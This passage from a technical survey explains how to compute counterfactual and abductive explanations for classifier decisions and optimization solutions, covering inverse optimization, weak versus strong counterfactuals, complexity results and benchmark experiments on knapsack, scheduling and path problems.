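Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on 3,755 decisions from 21 public datasets with 7 to 60 inputs each. For every dataset, they trained an XGBoost ensemble with 50 trees per class and a neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. They used a MaxSAT solver for the ensembles and the integer programming solver Gurobi for the networks. The method produced an explanation for every decision by both types of classifier.

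| Average per decision | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Inputs in the support | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of inputs free to vary | 58% | 17% |
| Time | 2.1 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

The median explanation changed one input. For the ensembles, the researchers also tried to list the closest-world counterfactuals, but 428 of the 3,755 runs reached the five-minute time limit. The completed lists had a median of 19 cases, and the longest had 17,697.

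The 58% for tree ensembles somewhat overstates the guarantee because it includes inputs that the classifier never uses. In one dataset, the ensemble used only one of the 58 inputs, so the other 57 were trivially free. Among the inputs that the ensembles used, 49% were free.

The guarantees for neural networks were much weaker. In 22% of cases, the explanation covered only the witness. This was partly because 35% of the witnesses lay almost exactly on the boundary between two decisions, where a small change to almost any other input could reverse the result. Moving the witness away from the boundary in step 2 took about 4 milliseconds on average. It raised the share of free inputs to 22% and lowered the share of explanations that covered only the witness to 12%.

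The researchers also compared their explanations with three popular methods that each return one case with a different decision. DiCE tries to change few inputs, Growing Spheres searches at increasing distances from the original case, and the method of Wachter and colleagues minimizes the total size of the changes.

| Method | Inputs changed, trees | Inputs changed, networks | Success rate, trees | Success rate, networks |
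|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 2.0 | 2.1 | 100% | 100% |
| DiCE | 2.3 | 2.1 | almost 100% | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.5 | 9.8 | 100% | 98% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.6 | 20.1 | 92% | 89% |

The success rate is the share of decisions for which the method returned a case that the classifier actually decided differently. The comparison is a little unfair to the last method, which doesn't try to limit the number of changes. DiCE is a stronger competitor and was about four times as fast as the conjunctive method on tree ensembles. It also sometimes changed fewer inputs, because the conjunctive method finds a minimal set but not necessarily a smallest one. For the neural network on one dataset, DiCE changed 4.2 inputs on average and the conjunctive method changed 6.1.

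An abductive explanation can also add a guarantee to a counterfactual that another method has found, but it may show that some of the changes were unnecessary. In 23% of DiCE's counterfactuals for tree ensembles, the applicant could have skipped at least one recommended change and still got the new decision.

### Finding the smallest change

A person who has to raise an income or pay off a debt will care about the amount as well as the number of changes. For tree ensembles, a solver can compute the smallest amount exactly. Each tree compares an input with fixed thresholds, so two values between the same neighbouring thresholds lead to the same leaves. The solver therefore only has to choose an interval for each input, and the size of the change is the distance from the present value to that interval.

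In *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026) used this idea in a constraint programming model and compared the model with other exact approaches on ten datasets. Their model performed best overall. MaxSAT did particularly well on forests in which each tree casts one vote, and integer programming was competitive when the same model could be reused for many questions, which made the time to build it matter less.

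Exactness matters because faster approximate methods regularly recommend much larger changes than necessary, sometimes more than ten times as large, according to Khouna and colleagues. The excess may also differ between similar applicants, so that one is told to make nearly the smallest change that would work and another to change far more than the classifier requires.

### How hard the problem is

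The main objection to all these methods is that exact answers may take too long for large classifiers. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about this. No known algorithm solves every case of an *NP-hard* problem in time bounded by a polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

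| Classifier | Finding a smallest change |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | polynomial time |
| Single linear classifier | polynomial time |
| Tree ensemble | NP-hard |
| ReLU neural network | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbours, yes/no inputs | NP-hard |

Extra requirements can make an easy problem hard. If the new case must also be plausible according to a neural network, the problem becomes NP-hard even for a linear classifier.

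Even an approximate answer can be hard to find. Artelt and colleagues studied a common version of the problem, which minimizes a weighted sum of the error in reaching the wanted output and the size of the change. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for neural networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour methods, all with yes/no inputs. The proofs rely on the hardness of satisfying logical formulas. A small network can represent a formula and give the wanted output only when the formula is true, so finding any successful change can be as hard as satisfying the formula.

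They conclude that it may be reasonable to accept a good enough explanation instead of looking for the best one. But they point out that their results concern the worst case, mostly for yes/no or categorical inputs, and give little information about typical cases. Whether "good enough" is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for. A developer looking for a defect may not mind an unnecessary change, but an applicant who has to make the change probably will.

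Many NP-hard problems are manageable in practice. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, cite evidence that better algorithms and hardware have made integer programming between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. The tests on tree ensembles support this view, since solving took seconds for ensembles of ordinary size for tabular data.

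The networks in the conjunctive tests were small, with at most 1,121 parameters. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025) found that earlier methods can fail to find even one counterfactual for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLU units. Their program, FaVeX, uses a *verifier*, which tries to prove that the decision stays the same when certain inputs vary by up to a set amount. The verifier returns a proof or a case with a different decision, or runs out of time without an answer.

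Earlier methods included an input in the explanation whenever the verifier ran out of time. FaVeX puts such inputs into a separate group of "unknowns" and also lets them vary when it tests the remaining inputs, which makes it easier to find cases with a different decision. When a network with about 230,000 ReLU units classified an image of a digit, the earlier kind of explanation covered much of the image. FaVeX identified a small group of pixels for which the verifier had found a different decision, and these suggested a recognizable change from one digit into another.

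This only partly answers the objection. When FaVeX finds a different decision for a pixel, the new case may also change any of the pixels that FaVeX had already allowed to vary. The highlighted pixels are therefore not a minimal set of changes, and the explanation is closer to an abductive one. The same is true of *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026), which uses estimated bounds on a network's output to discard irrelevant inputs. On medium-sized and large networks, it produced smaller abductive explanations in less time than an earlier program, VeriX+.

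An organisation that expects to explain its refusals can also consider how much computation the explanations will take when it chooses a classifier. Vidal and Ferry repeat the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's advice to prefer models that people can understand directly whenever possible. A single decision tree is one such model, and an algorithm can find its exact smallest change in polynomial time. If the tree is nearly as accurate as the neural network, a lender has little reason to use the network.

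## Changing the objective so that the requested outcome is chosen

Project C in GRANTS was not chosen only because the best plan that included it was worth 2 less than A and B together. When a request is possible but something else scores better, the explanation has to include how the scores would need to change for the request to be chosen.

These scores depend on the *weights* in the objective, the numbers that multiply the variables before they are added up. In GRANTS, the weights are the values 9, 6 and 7. In a delivery schedule, they might be the priorities of the orders.

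### Inverse optimization

Let c be the list of present weights, x a solution and X the set of all feasible solutions. The objective is c·x, short for c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The *forward problem*, which the solver has already solved, is to find the x in X with the highest c·x. Inverse optimization works backwards. Someone names a feasible solution t, and the task is to find new weights d, as close as possible to c, that make t optimal:

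- minimize |d₁ − c₁| + … + |dₙ − cₙ|
- subject to d·t = max {d·x : x in X}, with d in D.

D is the set of weights that the explanation may use, such as whole numbers between 0 and 20. If the objective is a cost, min replaces max.

The people behind C never named a complete plan. They would accept any plan that includes C, so Korikov and colleagues defined a more general task, the *nearest counterfactual explanation problem*. Let Q be the set of feasible solutions that meet the request. The quantity to minimize is the same, but the condition becomes:

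- max {d·x : x in Q} = max {d·x : x in X}, with d in D.

In GRANTS, this means the best plan with C must be as good as the best plan overall. If Q has only one member, the problem is ordinary inverse optimization. X stays the same because new weights change the ranking of the plans but not which ones the fund can afford. Changes to costs, capacities and limits are harder to handle and need other methods.

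Korikov and colleagues presented this definition as new. Korikov notes in the master's thesis *Counterfactual Explanations for Discrete Optimization* (2022) that Lizhi Wang had published a similar problem in 2013, and that the team learned of it only in February 2022. Wang's paper did not connect the problem with explanations.

### One yes/no variable and one weight

C's people mainly want to know what value C would have needed with everything else unchanged. Korikov and colleagues proved that a solver can find that value with one extra run.

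Let v₁ be the value of the best plan with C, and v₀ the value of the best plan without it. Raising C's value by r adds exactly r to the value of every plan with C and doesn't affect other plans, so the best plan with C is then worth v₁ + r and the best plan without it is still worth v₀. These are equal when r = v₀ − v₁. With any smaller rise, the best plan without C is still worth more. C's new value is therefore its old value plus v₀ − v₁.

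For GRANTS, this gives 7 + (15 − 13) = 9. The required change is the margin of 2, which Lera-Leri and colleagues would have left out of the explanation as an undesirable number.

The team behind a funded project can use the same reasoning to find out how secure its grant is. The best plan without A is worth 13, so A's value could fall by 2, from 9 to 7, before another plan tied with the current one. The best plan without B is A alone, worth 9, because A leaves 4 units of money and C costs 5. B's value could therefore fall by 6, from 6 to 0, before that plan tied.

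The result also covers weighted MaxSAT, so it applies to the weighted corrections for BOOKING. With weights of 3 for (a), 2 for (b) and 1 for each of the others, the solver dropped (c) and (e), which have a total weight of 2. The group may ask why the solver dropped (c), the 14:00 finish. Any correction that keeps (c) has a total weight of at least 3, so the weight of (c) would have to rise from 1 to 2.

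Such answers help only people who know what the weights mean. In an example from Korikov, a customer asks why a delivery will take two weeks instead of one. The answer "priority 3 instead of priority 1" would mean little to her until she learned that priority 1 is standard shipping for $30 and priority 3 is express shipping for $100. She could then pay the extra $70 or object that it is too much to save a week.

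### Weak and strong counterfactuals

Raising C's value to 10 guarantees it a grant, because B and C together are then worth 16, while A and B are worth 15. At 9, the two pairs tie at 15, so the solver may still return A and B.

In *Counterfactual explanations for linear optimization*, Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2026) call a change a *weak counterfactual* if some optimal solution then meets the request, and a *strong counterfactual* if every optimal solution does. For C, 9 is the smallest weak counterfactual and 10 is the smallest strong one.

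They point out that Korikov and colleagues use the weak definition. The wording Korikov and colleagues suggest for their explanations is therefore too strong. It tells a person who missed out on a service that, if the benefit had risen to the computed value, "you would have been offered the service." But at that value there is only a tie, so C's people could raise their score to 9, apply again and be refused again.

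Strong counterfactuals also give an answer when the request was tied from the start. Suppose again that the fund turned down a project D with the same cost and value as B. The smallest weak change is no change, but the fund can truthfully tell D's people that one more point of value, 7 instead of 6, would have guaranteed their grant.

The step from 9 to 10 depends on the values being whole numbers. If the fund scored in half points, 9.5 would be enough. If it allowed any number, C would win at any value above 9, but not at 9 itself, so there would be no smallest strong change. Engelhardt and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only whole-number data. Someone who needs fractions can choose a smallest step or a required margin in advance.

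The extra change is often small, but finding it can take much longer. Kurtz and colleagues used data for Syria to test a model that chooses the cheapest food basket that meets a list of nutritional requirements. In one scenario, a supplier is short of milk and wheat and asks how prices would have to change for the basket to contain neither.

| | Wheat price | Wheat-soya blend price | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
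| Weak | up 19.3% | down 18.3% | 2.8 seconds |
| Strong | up 19.6% | down 18.3% | 566 seconds |

### When the variable is a time

The simple formula works because a yes/no variable's weight counts either once or not at all. With finishing times, a job's weight counts in every schedule, because every job finishes at some point.

Suppose a machine must run two jobs, X and Y, one after the other. X takes 2 hours and has weight 4. Y takes 3 hours and has weight 3. The solver minimizes the sum of each job's weight times its finishing time. If X goes first, X finishes at hour 2 and Y at hour 5, for a total of 4 × 2 + 3 × 5 = 23. If Y goes first, the total is 3 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 29. So the solver puts X first, and Y's owner asks why Y does not finish by hour 3.

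| Y's weight | Total with X first | Total with Y first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23 | 29 |
| 5 | 33 | 35 |
| 6 | 38 | 38 |
| 7 | 43 | 41 |

Each one-point increase in Y's weight adds 5 to one total and 3 to the other, so the initial gap of 6 shrinks by 2 per point. Y ties for first place at weight 6 and wins at 7.

With many jobs, the best schedule can change as the weight rises, so nobody knows in advance how fast the gap will shrink. Korikov and colleagues proved that it never grows. Suppose the request is to finish a job by hour m, and the job's weight rises by 1. The total rises by at most m for any schedule that meets the request, and by at least m + 1 for any other schedule, because it finishes the job at hour m + 1 or later. The gap therefore shrinks by at least 1 each time until it disappears, and it does not return.

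This property is called *monotonicity*, and it makes binary search possible. The search needs an upper limit, a weight that certainly works. One such weight is W, the sum of the weighted finishing times of all the other jobs in any one schedule that meets the request. If the job itself has weight W, this schedule's weighted total is at most W + mW, while any schedule that misses the request has a total of at least (m + 1)W, which is the same amount. In the example, the only other job is X, which finishes at hour 5 when Y goes first, so W is 4 × 5 = 20.

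The search then covers weights 4 to 20. Each round compares the best schedule that meets the request with the best one that doesn't. The search tries 12 and then 8, which both work. Weight 6 produces a tie, which counts as a success for a weak counterfactual. Weight 5 fails, so the answer is 6. For a strong counterfactual, a tie counts as a failure, so the search tries 12, 8, 6 and 7 and returns 7. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the range.

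The weight Y needs may be higher than the scale allows. If a hospital's urgency scores stop at 5, no permitted score would put Y first. Monotonicity also fails for requests to finish at an exact hour. Suppose a third job Z, with length 3 and weight 12, joins the queue. If Y's weight is between 7 and 11, it runs between Z and X and finishes at exactly hour 6, as requested. At 13 it runs before Z and finishes at hour 3, so the request fails again.

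### Several weights at once

The client of Korikov and Beck who wanted two orders on particular days could pay to raise the priority of either. Finding the cheapest combination calls for inverse optimization in full, which needs a single target solution, but many delivery schedules have those two orders on the right days. Korikov and Beck proved that it is safe to choose the target first:

1. Add the requested values as constraints and solve the forward problem with the original weights. The result is the best solution that meets the request.
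2. Use inverse optimization to find the smallest change that makes this solution optimal.

The proof uses the fact that all solutions that meet the request give the same values to the variables it names. Changing the weights of those variables therefore changes the objective values of all these solutions by the same amount. No other weight changes, so the solutions stay in the same order, and the one that was best originally is still the best of them under any permitted weights.

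The method can fail unless the request fixes exact values and only the weights of the variables it names may change. Suppose GRANTS also includes a project E, with a cost of 5 and a value of 5. The best plan is still A and B. Suppose also that the applicants behind C submitted E, and that only E's value can still change. The best plan with C is B and C, worth 13, so step 1 makes this the target. Changing E's value can never make that plan beat A and B, so step 2 reports that no explanation exists. But if E's value rises from 5 to 8, C and E together cost 10 and are worth 15, which ties with A and B. The method misses this explanation because step 1 chooses the target using the original values, before step 2 considers changing them.

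A similar problem arises if the request allows a range, such as delivery within a week. Schedules that meet the request can then have different delivery dates for the same order, so giving that order a higher priority helps some of these schedules more than others.

### The cutting-plane algorithm

Step 2 is difficult because the target has to be at least as good as every feasible solution, and there may be far too many to list. Wang's algorithm for inverse integer programming, published in 2009, lists only those that turn out to matter. It alternates between two problems:

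- The *master problem* finds the smallest change of weights that makes the target at least as good as every solution on the list so far.
- The *subproblem* is the forward problem with these new weights. If its best solution is no better than the target, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, this solution joins the list.

The name comes from the way each addition to the list cuts off weights that would not have worked. Suppose someone asks the GRANTS fund why A is in the plan and C is not. The values of A and C may change, but B's value stays at 6. The best plan that includes C and leaves out A is B and C, so this is the target.

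| Round | List | Master problem | Subproblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | No change: the target is worth 13 | A and B, worth 15: add to the list |
| 2 | A and B | Raise C to 9: the target is worth 15 | Nothing worth more than 15: stop |

In round 2, the master problem requires d_A + 6 ≤ d_C + 6, which simplifies to d_A ≤ d_C. Once that holds, none of the other affordable plans can beat B and C, so they never need to be added to the list.

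The smallest possible total change is 2, and three whole-number changes achieve it: C rises to 9, A falls to 7, or both become 8. The solver returns one of these arbitrarily. C's people can act on only the first, so the fund should also hold A's value constant, even though the question mentions A. The two-step method remains valid because its proof covers every permitted choice of weights.

All three forms are weak counterfactuals. For strong ones, Engelhardt and colleagues require the target's objective value to be at least 1 better than that of every solution that does not meet the request. The subproblem then searches only among those solutions, which here are the plans with A + (1 − C) ≥ 1, meaning that A is in, C is out, or both. The master problem now requires d_C ≥ d_A + 1, and the smallest total change is 3, achieved for example by raising C to 10.

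Stopping the algorithm early is risky. Until the last round, the master problem has seen only some of the competing solutions, so the change it proposes may be too small. In round 1, it proposed no change. If a system ran out of time and reported its latest weights, it would give the person a change that doesn't work.

### Inverse constraint programming

Wang's algorithm uses linear programming for the master problem and integer programming for the subproblem. Integer programming requires the modeller to write every condition as a linear inequality. Constraint programming lets the modeller state a condition such as "these jobs must not overlap" directly. Constraint programming solvers have special methods for such conditions, so they often do well on scheduling. Korikov and Beck introduced *inverse constraint programming*, which uses a constraint programming solver for one or both parts of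 Wang's algorithm. They call the algorithm a hybrid when the constraint programming solver handles only one part.

The subproblem can also stop early. Any solution that beats the target proves that the current weights are wrong, so the subproblem doesn't need to find the best one. Once it has found such a solution and has run for a set time, here one second, the solution goes on the list and the master problem runs again. If it hasn't found one by then, it continues until it does or proves that none exists. Early stopping therefore never affects the final answer. The 2021 paper describes the idea as new, but Korikov credits it to Merve Bodur and colleagues.

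They tested the algorithms on two kinds of problem, with five minutes for each question:

- **Knapsack problems**, which have the same form as GRANTS, with 20, 30 or 40 items. Each question asked why 5, 10 or 15 randomly chosen items were not treated the opposite way.
- **Schedules for one machine** with 5, 10 or 15 jobs, each with a release date before which it cannot start. Each question asked why between 2 and 8 of the jobs did not start at certain other times.

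There were 180 questions of each kind. The table adds up the results over all sizes.

| Master problem | Subproblem | Knapsack: solved | Schedules: explained | Schedules: no explanation exists | Schedules: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 4 | 48 | 0 | 132 |
| Constraint | Integer | 4 | 49 | 0 | 131 |
| Integer | Constraint | 127 | 80 | 78 | 22 |
| Integer | Constraint, early stopping | 163 | 84 | 92 | 4 |
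| Integer | Integer | 180 | 87 | 90 | 3 |
| Integer | Integer, early stopping | 180 | 88 | 90 | 2 |

Constraint programming was a poor choice for the master problem, whose simple linear form suits integer programming. It did much better in the subproblem, especially with early stopping. Korikov and Beck suspect that without early stopping, the constraint solver spends too long proving that a solution is the best possible.

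They rate the hybrid with early stopping as the best method for schedules overall, based on average times, but it settled 176 of the 180 questions, while integer programming alone settled 178. For problems of this size, an organisation that already has an integer programming model has little reason to build a second model just to explain its decisions.

### Requests that no weights can satisfy

Together, the methods settled all 180 scheduling questions. In 92 cases there was no explanation, because no permitted weights would have produced the requested start times.

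| Jobs in the schedule | Jobs in the question | Questions with no explanation, of 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 10 | 4, 6, 8 | 8, 15, 16 |
| 15 | 4, 6, 8 | 12, 15, 18 |

These requests were all possible, because Korikov and Beck built each one by choosing a random order for some of the jobs, finding the best schedule with that order, and asking for its start times. But some possible schedules would not be chosen under any weights. Suppose a machine has only two jobs. Y takes three hours and can start immediately, while Z cannot start before hour 5. Someone asks for Y to run after Z. Y could run first without delaying Z, so if finishing Y earlier has any value, the solver will never run it after Z.

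The knapsack questions always had an answer, because the solver will choose the wanted items over the unwanted ones if the wanted items become valuable enough and the unwanted ones worthless. One-weight questions, which ask for an item to be included or a job to finish by a certain hour, also always have an answer, provided that the request is possible and the weight can rise without limit. Questions that ask for exact times may not have one.

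Korikov and Beck admit that it is not particularly helpful to tell people that they would not have got what they wanted in any world. Korikov thinks this information could be useful to some, such as a traffic engineer who wants to know whether different travel costs could ever make drivers take a certain route. For everyone else, the thesis suggests looking for weights that bring the request as close as possible to optimal. Asking for less is often simpler. For example, Y's owner probably cares about finishing by a certain hour rather than starting at an exact time.

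### More general questions

The two-step method cannot answer such looser questions when they involve several jobs. *Objective-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Discrete Optimization* (Korikov and Beck, 2023) presents an algorithm, NCXplain, that can. In the paper's example, a factory manager asks why jobs 1 and 2 will not both finish within a week. The four jobs have priorities 4, 4, 3 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation is that jobs 1 and 2 would both have finished in time if the priorities had been 5, 5, 2 and 2.

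NCXplain also alternates between a master problem and a subproblem, but its master problem chooses the new weights and the target, a solution that meets the request, at the same time. In the example with project E, it could pick C and E as the target and raise E's value to 8. The algorithm stops when the target is optimal, or when the subproblem returns another solution that meets the request.

This freedom makes the master problem much harder because its constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown variables, so they are no longer linear. Korikov and Beck used Gurobi, which has accepted such constraints since version 9.0. They tested NCXplain with a limit of 30 minutes per question. They asked why a knapsack solution did not include at least three quarters of a chosen group of items, and why two to four jobs in a schedule did not finish earlier.

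| Problem | Size | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack | 250 items | 71 of 80 |
| Knapsack | 500 items | 66 of 80 |
| Knapsack | 1,000 items | 57 of 80 |
| Schedule | 6 jobs | 60 of 60 |
| Schedule | 9 jobs | 55 of 60 |
| Schedule | 12 jobs | 26 of 60 |

Explaining a schedule took far longer than making one. With 12 jobs, three of them in the question, finding a schedule took about 0.02 seconds and explaining it took 25 minutes on average. The true average is higher, because each unfinished run was counted as 30 minutes. Solving the master problem, about 13 times per question, took almost all of this time. The subproblems took a quarter of a second in total.

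Every question had an explanation this time, because Korikov and Beck had worked out when one must exist and designed the tests to meet that condition. The condition is mainly that at least one solution that meets the request gives some variable its best possible value, and that the explanation is allowed to have zero weights for all the other variables. In a schedule, for example, some job goes first and finishes as early as it can. If all the other jobs have zero weight, the schedule is optimal.

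This guarantee ensures only that an answer exists, so the answer may not be useful. An objective in which only one job matters is a poor explanation for a factory manager. It is also only a weak counterfactual, because any schedule that starts with the same job is equally good, whether or not it meets the request. If all the weights can be zero, every solution ties, and any possible request has a weak counterfactual. Korikov and Beck exclude this trivial case from their condition. NCXplain looks for the smallest change, so it will usually find something more sensible.

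Korikov and Beck also warn that the new weights may lead to a solution that differs from the old one in many ways besides the requested change. A manager who raises the priority of two jobs may find the rest of the month's schedule rearranged, which makes it hard to judge whether the change is worthwhile. They suggest penalizing differences between the two schedules as well as changes to the weights. They also suggest penalizing changes to some weights more than others, or limiting how many weights may change.

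Later work has made Wang's original algorithm faster. Korikov describes a method by Zhaoyang Duan and Lizhi Wang that generates several cuts in parallel and produces usable weights before the algorithm finishes, which makes stopping early less risky. Bodur and colleagues showed that restricting the subproblem's search to solutions near the target yields cuts sooner and reduces the number needed. Korikov and Beck expect both ideas to work for NCXplain too, but they have not tested either.

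## Changing the data in the constraints

Unlike a new weight, a new cost, capacity or limit can make some plans feasible and others infeasible. A request may then succeed because a better plan that meets it has become feasible, or because the better plans that didn't meet it no longer are. A change that looks helpful may also fail because it allows an even better plan that doesn't meet the request.

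### A larger fund, a smaller fund

In GRANTS, the best plan depends on the size of the fund as follows.

| Fund | Best plan | Value | Does C get a grant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | C | 7 | yes |
| 6 to 8 | A | 9 | no |
| 9 | B and C | 13 | yes |
| 10 (now) | A and B | 15 | no |
| 11 to 14 | A and C | 16 | yes |
| 15 or more | A, B and C | 22 | yes |

C gets a grant when the fund is 9, loses it at 10 and gets it back at 11. A fund of 9 cannot cover both A and B, so B and C get the grants. A fund of 10 can cover A and B. A fund of 11 can cover A and C, so B loses its grant.

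Cities that let residents vote on public projects have the same problem. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) calls a voting rule *limit monotonic* if raising the budget never drops a funded project. Some rules lack this property. In an example from *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (2018), a budget of 6 pays for projects b and c, but a budget of 7 pays for a and d instead.

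Binary search, which worked for a single weight, can therefore give a wrong answer. Suppose the fund has 8 units and we know that 12 would get C a grant. A binary search for the smallest amount above 8 that works would try 10, which fails, then 11, which works, and would report 11 even though the right answer is 9.

C's own price is easier to analyze, because lowering it makes every plan that includes C cheaper and changes no other plan. A lower price can therefore never make C lose its grant. *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* calls this property *discount monotonicity* and points out that without it, applicants would have to think strategically about their prices instead of keeping them low. C needs to ask for 4 instead of 5. A and C then cost exactly 10 and are worth 16, which is more than A and B are worth, so this is a strong counterfactual.

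By contrast, C would be funded if A's price were either higher or lower than its actual 6. If A cost 5, the fund could afford A and C. If A cost 7, the fund could no longer afford A and B, so it would fund B and C instead.

### A problem inside a problem

Engelhardt and colleagues studied changes to constraints when the solution must consist of whole numbers. Let p₀ be the present data, meaning the weights, costs and limits, and let p be the new data. The task is to choose p and a solution x so as to:

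- minimize the distance between p₀ and p,
- subject to: x is optimal for the forward problem with data p, x meets the request, and p is a permitted change.

This is a *bilevel* problem, because one of its conditions is itself an optimization problem. As written, it finds weak counterfactuals. A strong counterfactual requires every optimal solution to meet the request.

Bilevel problems of this kind are probably harder than the forward problems inside them. A yes/no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Can the fund afford a plan worth at least 15?" is in NP because the plan itself is the proof. For "Would some permitted change get C a grant?", the new data and the new plan can be offered as proof of a "yes", but checking them requires solving the forward problem again to make sure that no better plan exists.

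Engelhardt and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterfactual exists is *complete* for the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, meaning it is as hard as any question in that level. The level contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly using a machine that solves any NP problem instantly. The result holds for weak and strong counterfactuals, even if all the variables are yes/no and only one constraint can change. Unless the second level is no harder than NP, which most researchers doubt, nobody can rewrite every such question as a single integer program of manageable size. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help either, since an approximation algorithm would still have to find out whether any change works.

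The proof uses *knapsack interdiction*, which researchers already knew to be complete for the second level. *A simple (2+ε)-approximation for knapsack interdiction* (2026) defines an interdiction problem as one where an opponent deletes available resources, up to a limit, to make the best remaining solution as poor as possible. Suppose an opponent may delete one project from GRANTS and wants to keep the fund's best plan below 14. Deleting B works, because the best remaining plan is A alone, worth 9.

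We can restate this as a counterfactual question. The permitted changes add 10 to the cost of at most one project, which makes that project too expensive to choose. The request is for a plan worth at most 13. Such a plan is optimal after the change exactly when the deletion succeeds. A program that could answer every counterfactual question could therefore solve every knapsack interdiction problem.

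### Going through the possible values

The task is much simpler if only one limit can change and it must be a whole number. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest trying the possible limits in order of distance from the current one. For each, the solver compares the best solution that meets the request with the best solution overall. For the GRANTS fund, the nearest candidates are 9 and 11, and both work.

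When several numbers in a constraint can change, there are too many combinations to try. Their algorithm instead goes through the possible values of the *objective*. For each value v, it looks for the smallest change such that:

- a plan that meets the request and is worth exactly v is affordable,
- no plan worth more than v is affordable.

Any such change is a weak counterfactual because it makes the plan worth v optimal. The smallest weak counterfactual must occur at one of the values. For a strong counterfactual, the second condition also excludes plans that are worth exactly v but do not meet the request.

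Suppose the three costs and the fund can change by whole units, and the distance is the sum of the changes. A plan that includes C can have only four values.

| v | Plan | Smallest change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A, B and C | 5 | The fund has 15 |
| 16 | A and C | 1 | C asks for 4 |
| 13 | B and C | 1 | A asks for 7 |
| 7 | C | 5 | The fund has 5 |

There may be very many plans worth more than v, so the algorithm adds them to its list only as needed, like the cutting-plane algorithm for weights. For v = 13, it starts with an empty list and proposes no change, because B and C are already affordable together. It then looks for the cheapest plan worth more than 13, finds that A and B together are affordable, and adds that plan to the list. It might next propose raising A's cost to 7. No plan worth more than 13 is then affordable, so the search for this value ends.

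The algorithm also uses a lower bound to avoid trying every value. To compute the bound, the algorithm drops the first condition and finds how much the data must change just to exclude all the plans worth more than v. As v gets worse, there are more plans to exclude, so the bound can only rise. Once it reaches the size of the best change found so far, no later value can give a smaller change.

In GRANTS, the algorithm would start at 22 and find a change of 5, then find a change of 1 at 16. At 14, it would have to exclude A and B, which already takes a change of 1, so it could stop there without considering 13 or 7.

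The method works best when only one constraint can change. Excluding a plan then means making it break that constraint. If the fund also had limited staff hours, the algorithm could exclude a plan through either its cost or its hours, and would need extra yes/no variables to record which. With a long list of plans, these variables soon make the problem too hard to solve. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore give algorithms only for a single changeable constraint, although one of the algorithms also allows the objective to change.

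### How far the exact method gets

Engelhardt and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem similar to GRANTS, in which the solver picks the cheapest set of items whose total weight reaches a required minimum. The problems had 10, 20, 30 or 40 items. The questions were about why certain items were or were not in the solution, or why it contained no items from a group. The algorithm could change the data in the weight constraint by up to 5% and run for up to ten hours per question on one processor core.

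| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Smallest change found | 668 |
| No permitted change works | 250 |
| Out of time | 42 |
| Total | 960 |

Of the 42 questions that ran out of time, 32 had 40 items and 10 had 30. Of the 250 questions with no answer, 246 came from problems in which an item's cost was unrelated to its weight. A range wider than 5% might have produced answers for these. When a change existed, it averaged 0.25% of the weights and never exceeded 3%.

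The lower bound cut the number of values the algorithm had to consider by more than half. That was still a lot of work, because a question had 1,160 possible values on average. The count depends on the units, so a fund that records values in cents instead of euros has a hundred times as many possible values for the same decisions.

The best changes tended to leave the objective value close to the original, so a program could find good answers sooner by trying nearby values first. But it would then lose its main shortcut, the lower bound, which depends on going through the values in order.

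The smallest change is often one that the person asking could not make. In one problem with ten items, the solution consisted of items 1, 2 and 7, whose total weight exceeded the minimum by 43. The researchers computed a strong counterfactual for each of the other seven items. For four of them, the smallest change was to remove 44 units of weight from the three selected items, which put their total just below the minimum. Only two of the seven counterfactuals changed the weight of the item in question. If each item belonged to a different supplier, most of the rejected suppliers would learn only about changes to their competitors' items.

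A second test used shortest-path problems with a limited resource, such as a toll budget. In a small example, planners want to keep traffic out of a city centre. Lowering the toll on another road by one unit makes a shorter route around the centre affordable, so the solver chooses it.

For the larger tests, the researchers took 44 networks with 45 to 262 nodes and asked what changes to the resource weights, of at most 10%, would make the path avoid a certain node. They found weak counterfactuals for 22 of the networks, in 15 seconds on average and 63 seconds at most. Five of these needed no change because an equally good path already avoided the node. The networks are much larger than the 40-item problems, but the constraints that define a path were fixed and only the resource constraint could change. Solving time evidently depends more on the size of the changeable part than on the size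 of the whole problem.

### When there is no nearest change

When data can be fractional, there may be no smallest change, as with the strong counterfactual for C's value. Changing constraints can cause the same problem for weak counterfactuals. If the GRANTS fund could be any amount, C would get a grant at 9.99 and at 9.999, but not at 10. The set of valid changes is called *open* at this end because it does not include its boundary there.

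Kurtz and colleagues found the same difficulty in linear programs, whose variables can also take fractional values. In their simplest example, the solver minimizes x subject to a·x = a. Currently a is 0, so the constraint allows any x and the solver returns x = 0. If a is slightly above 0, x must be 1. Someone who wants x to be at least 1 can get it with any positive a, but there is no smallest change that works because there is no smallest positive number.

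With linear programs, the inner problem can be removed. Every linear program has a *dual*, a second linear program whose solutions bound the value of any solution to the first. If a solution and a dual solution have the same value, both are optimal. The condition "x is optimal" can therefore be written as a set of ordinary equations and inequalities.

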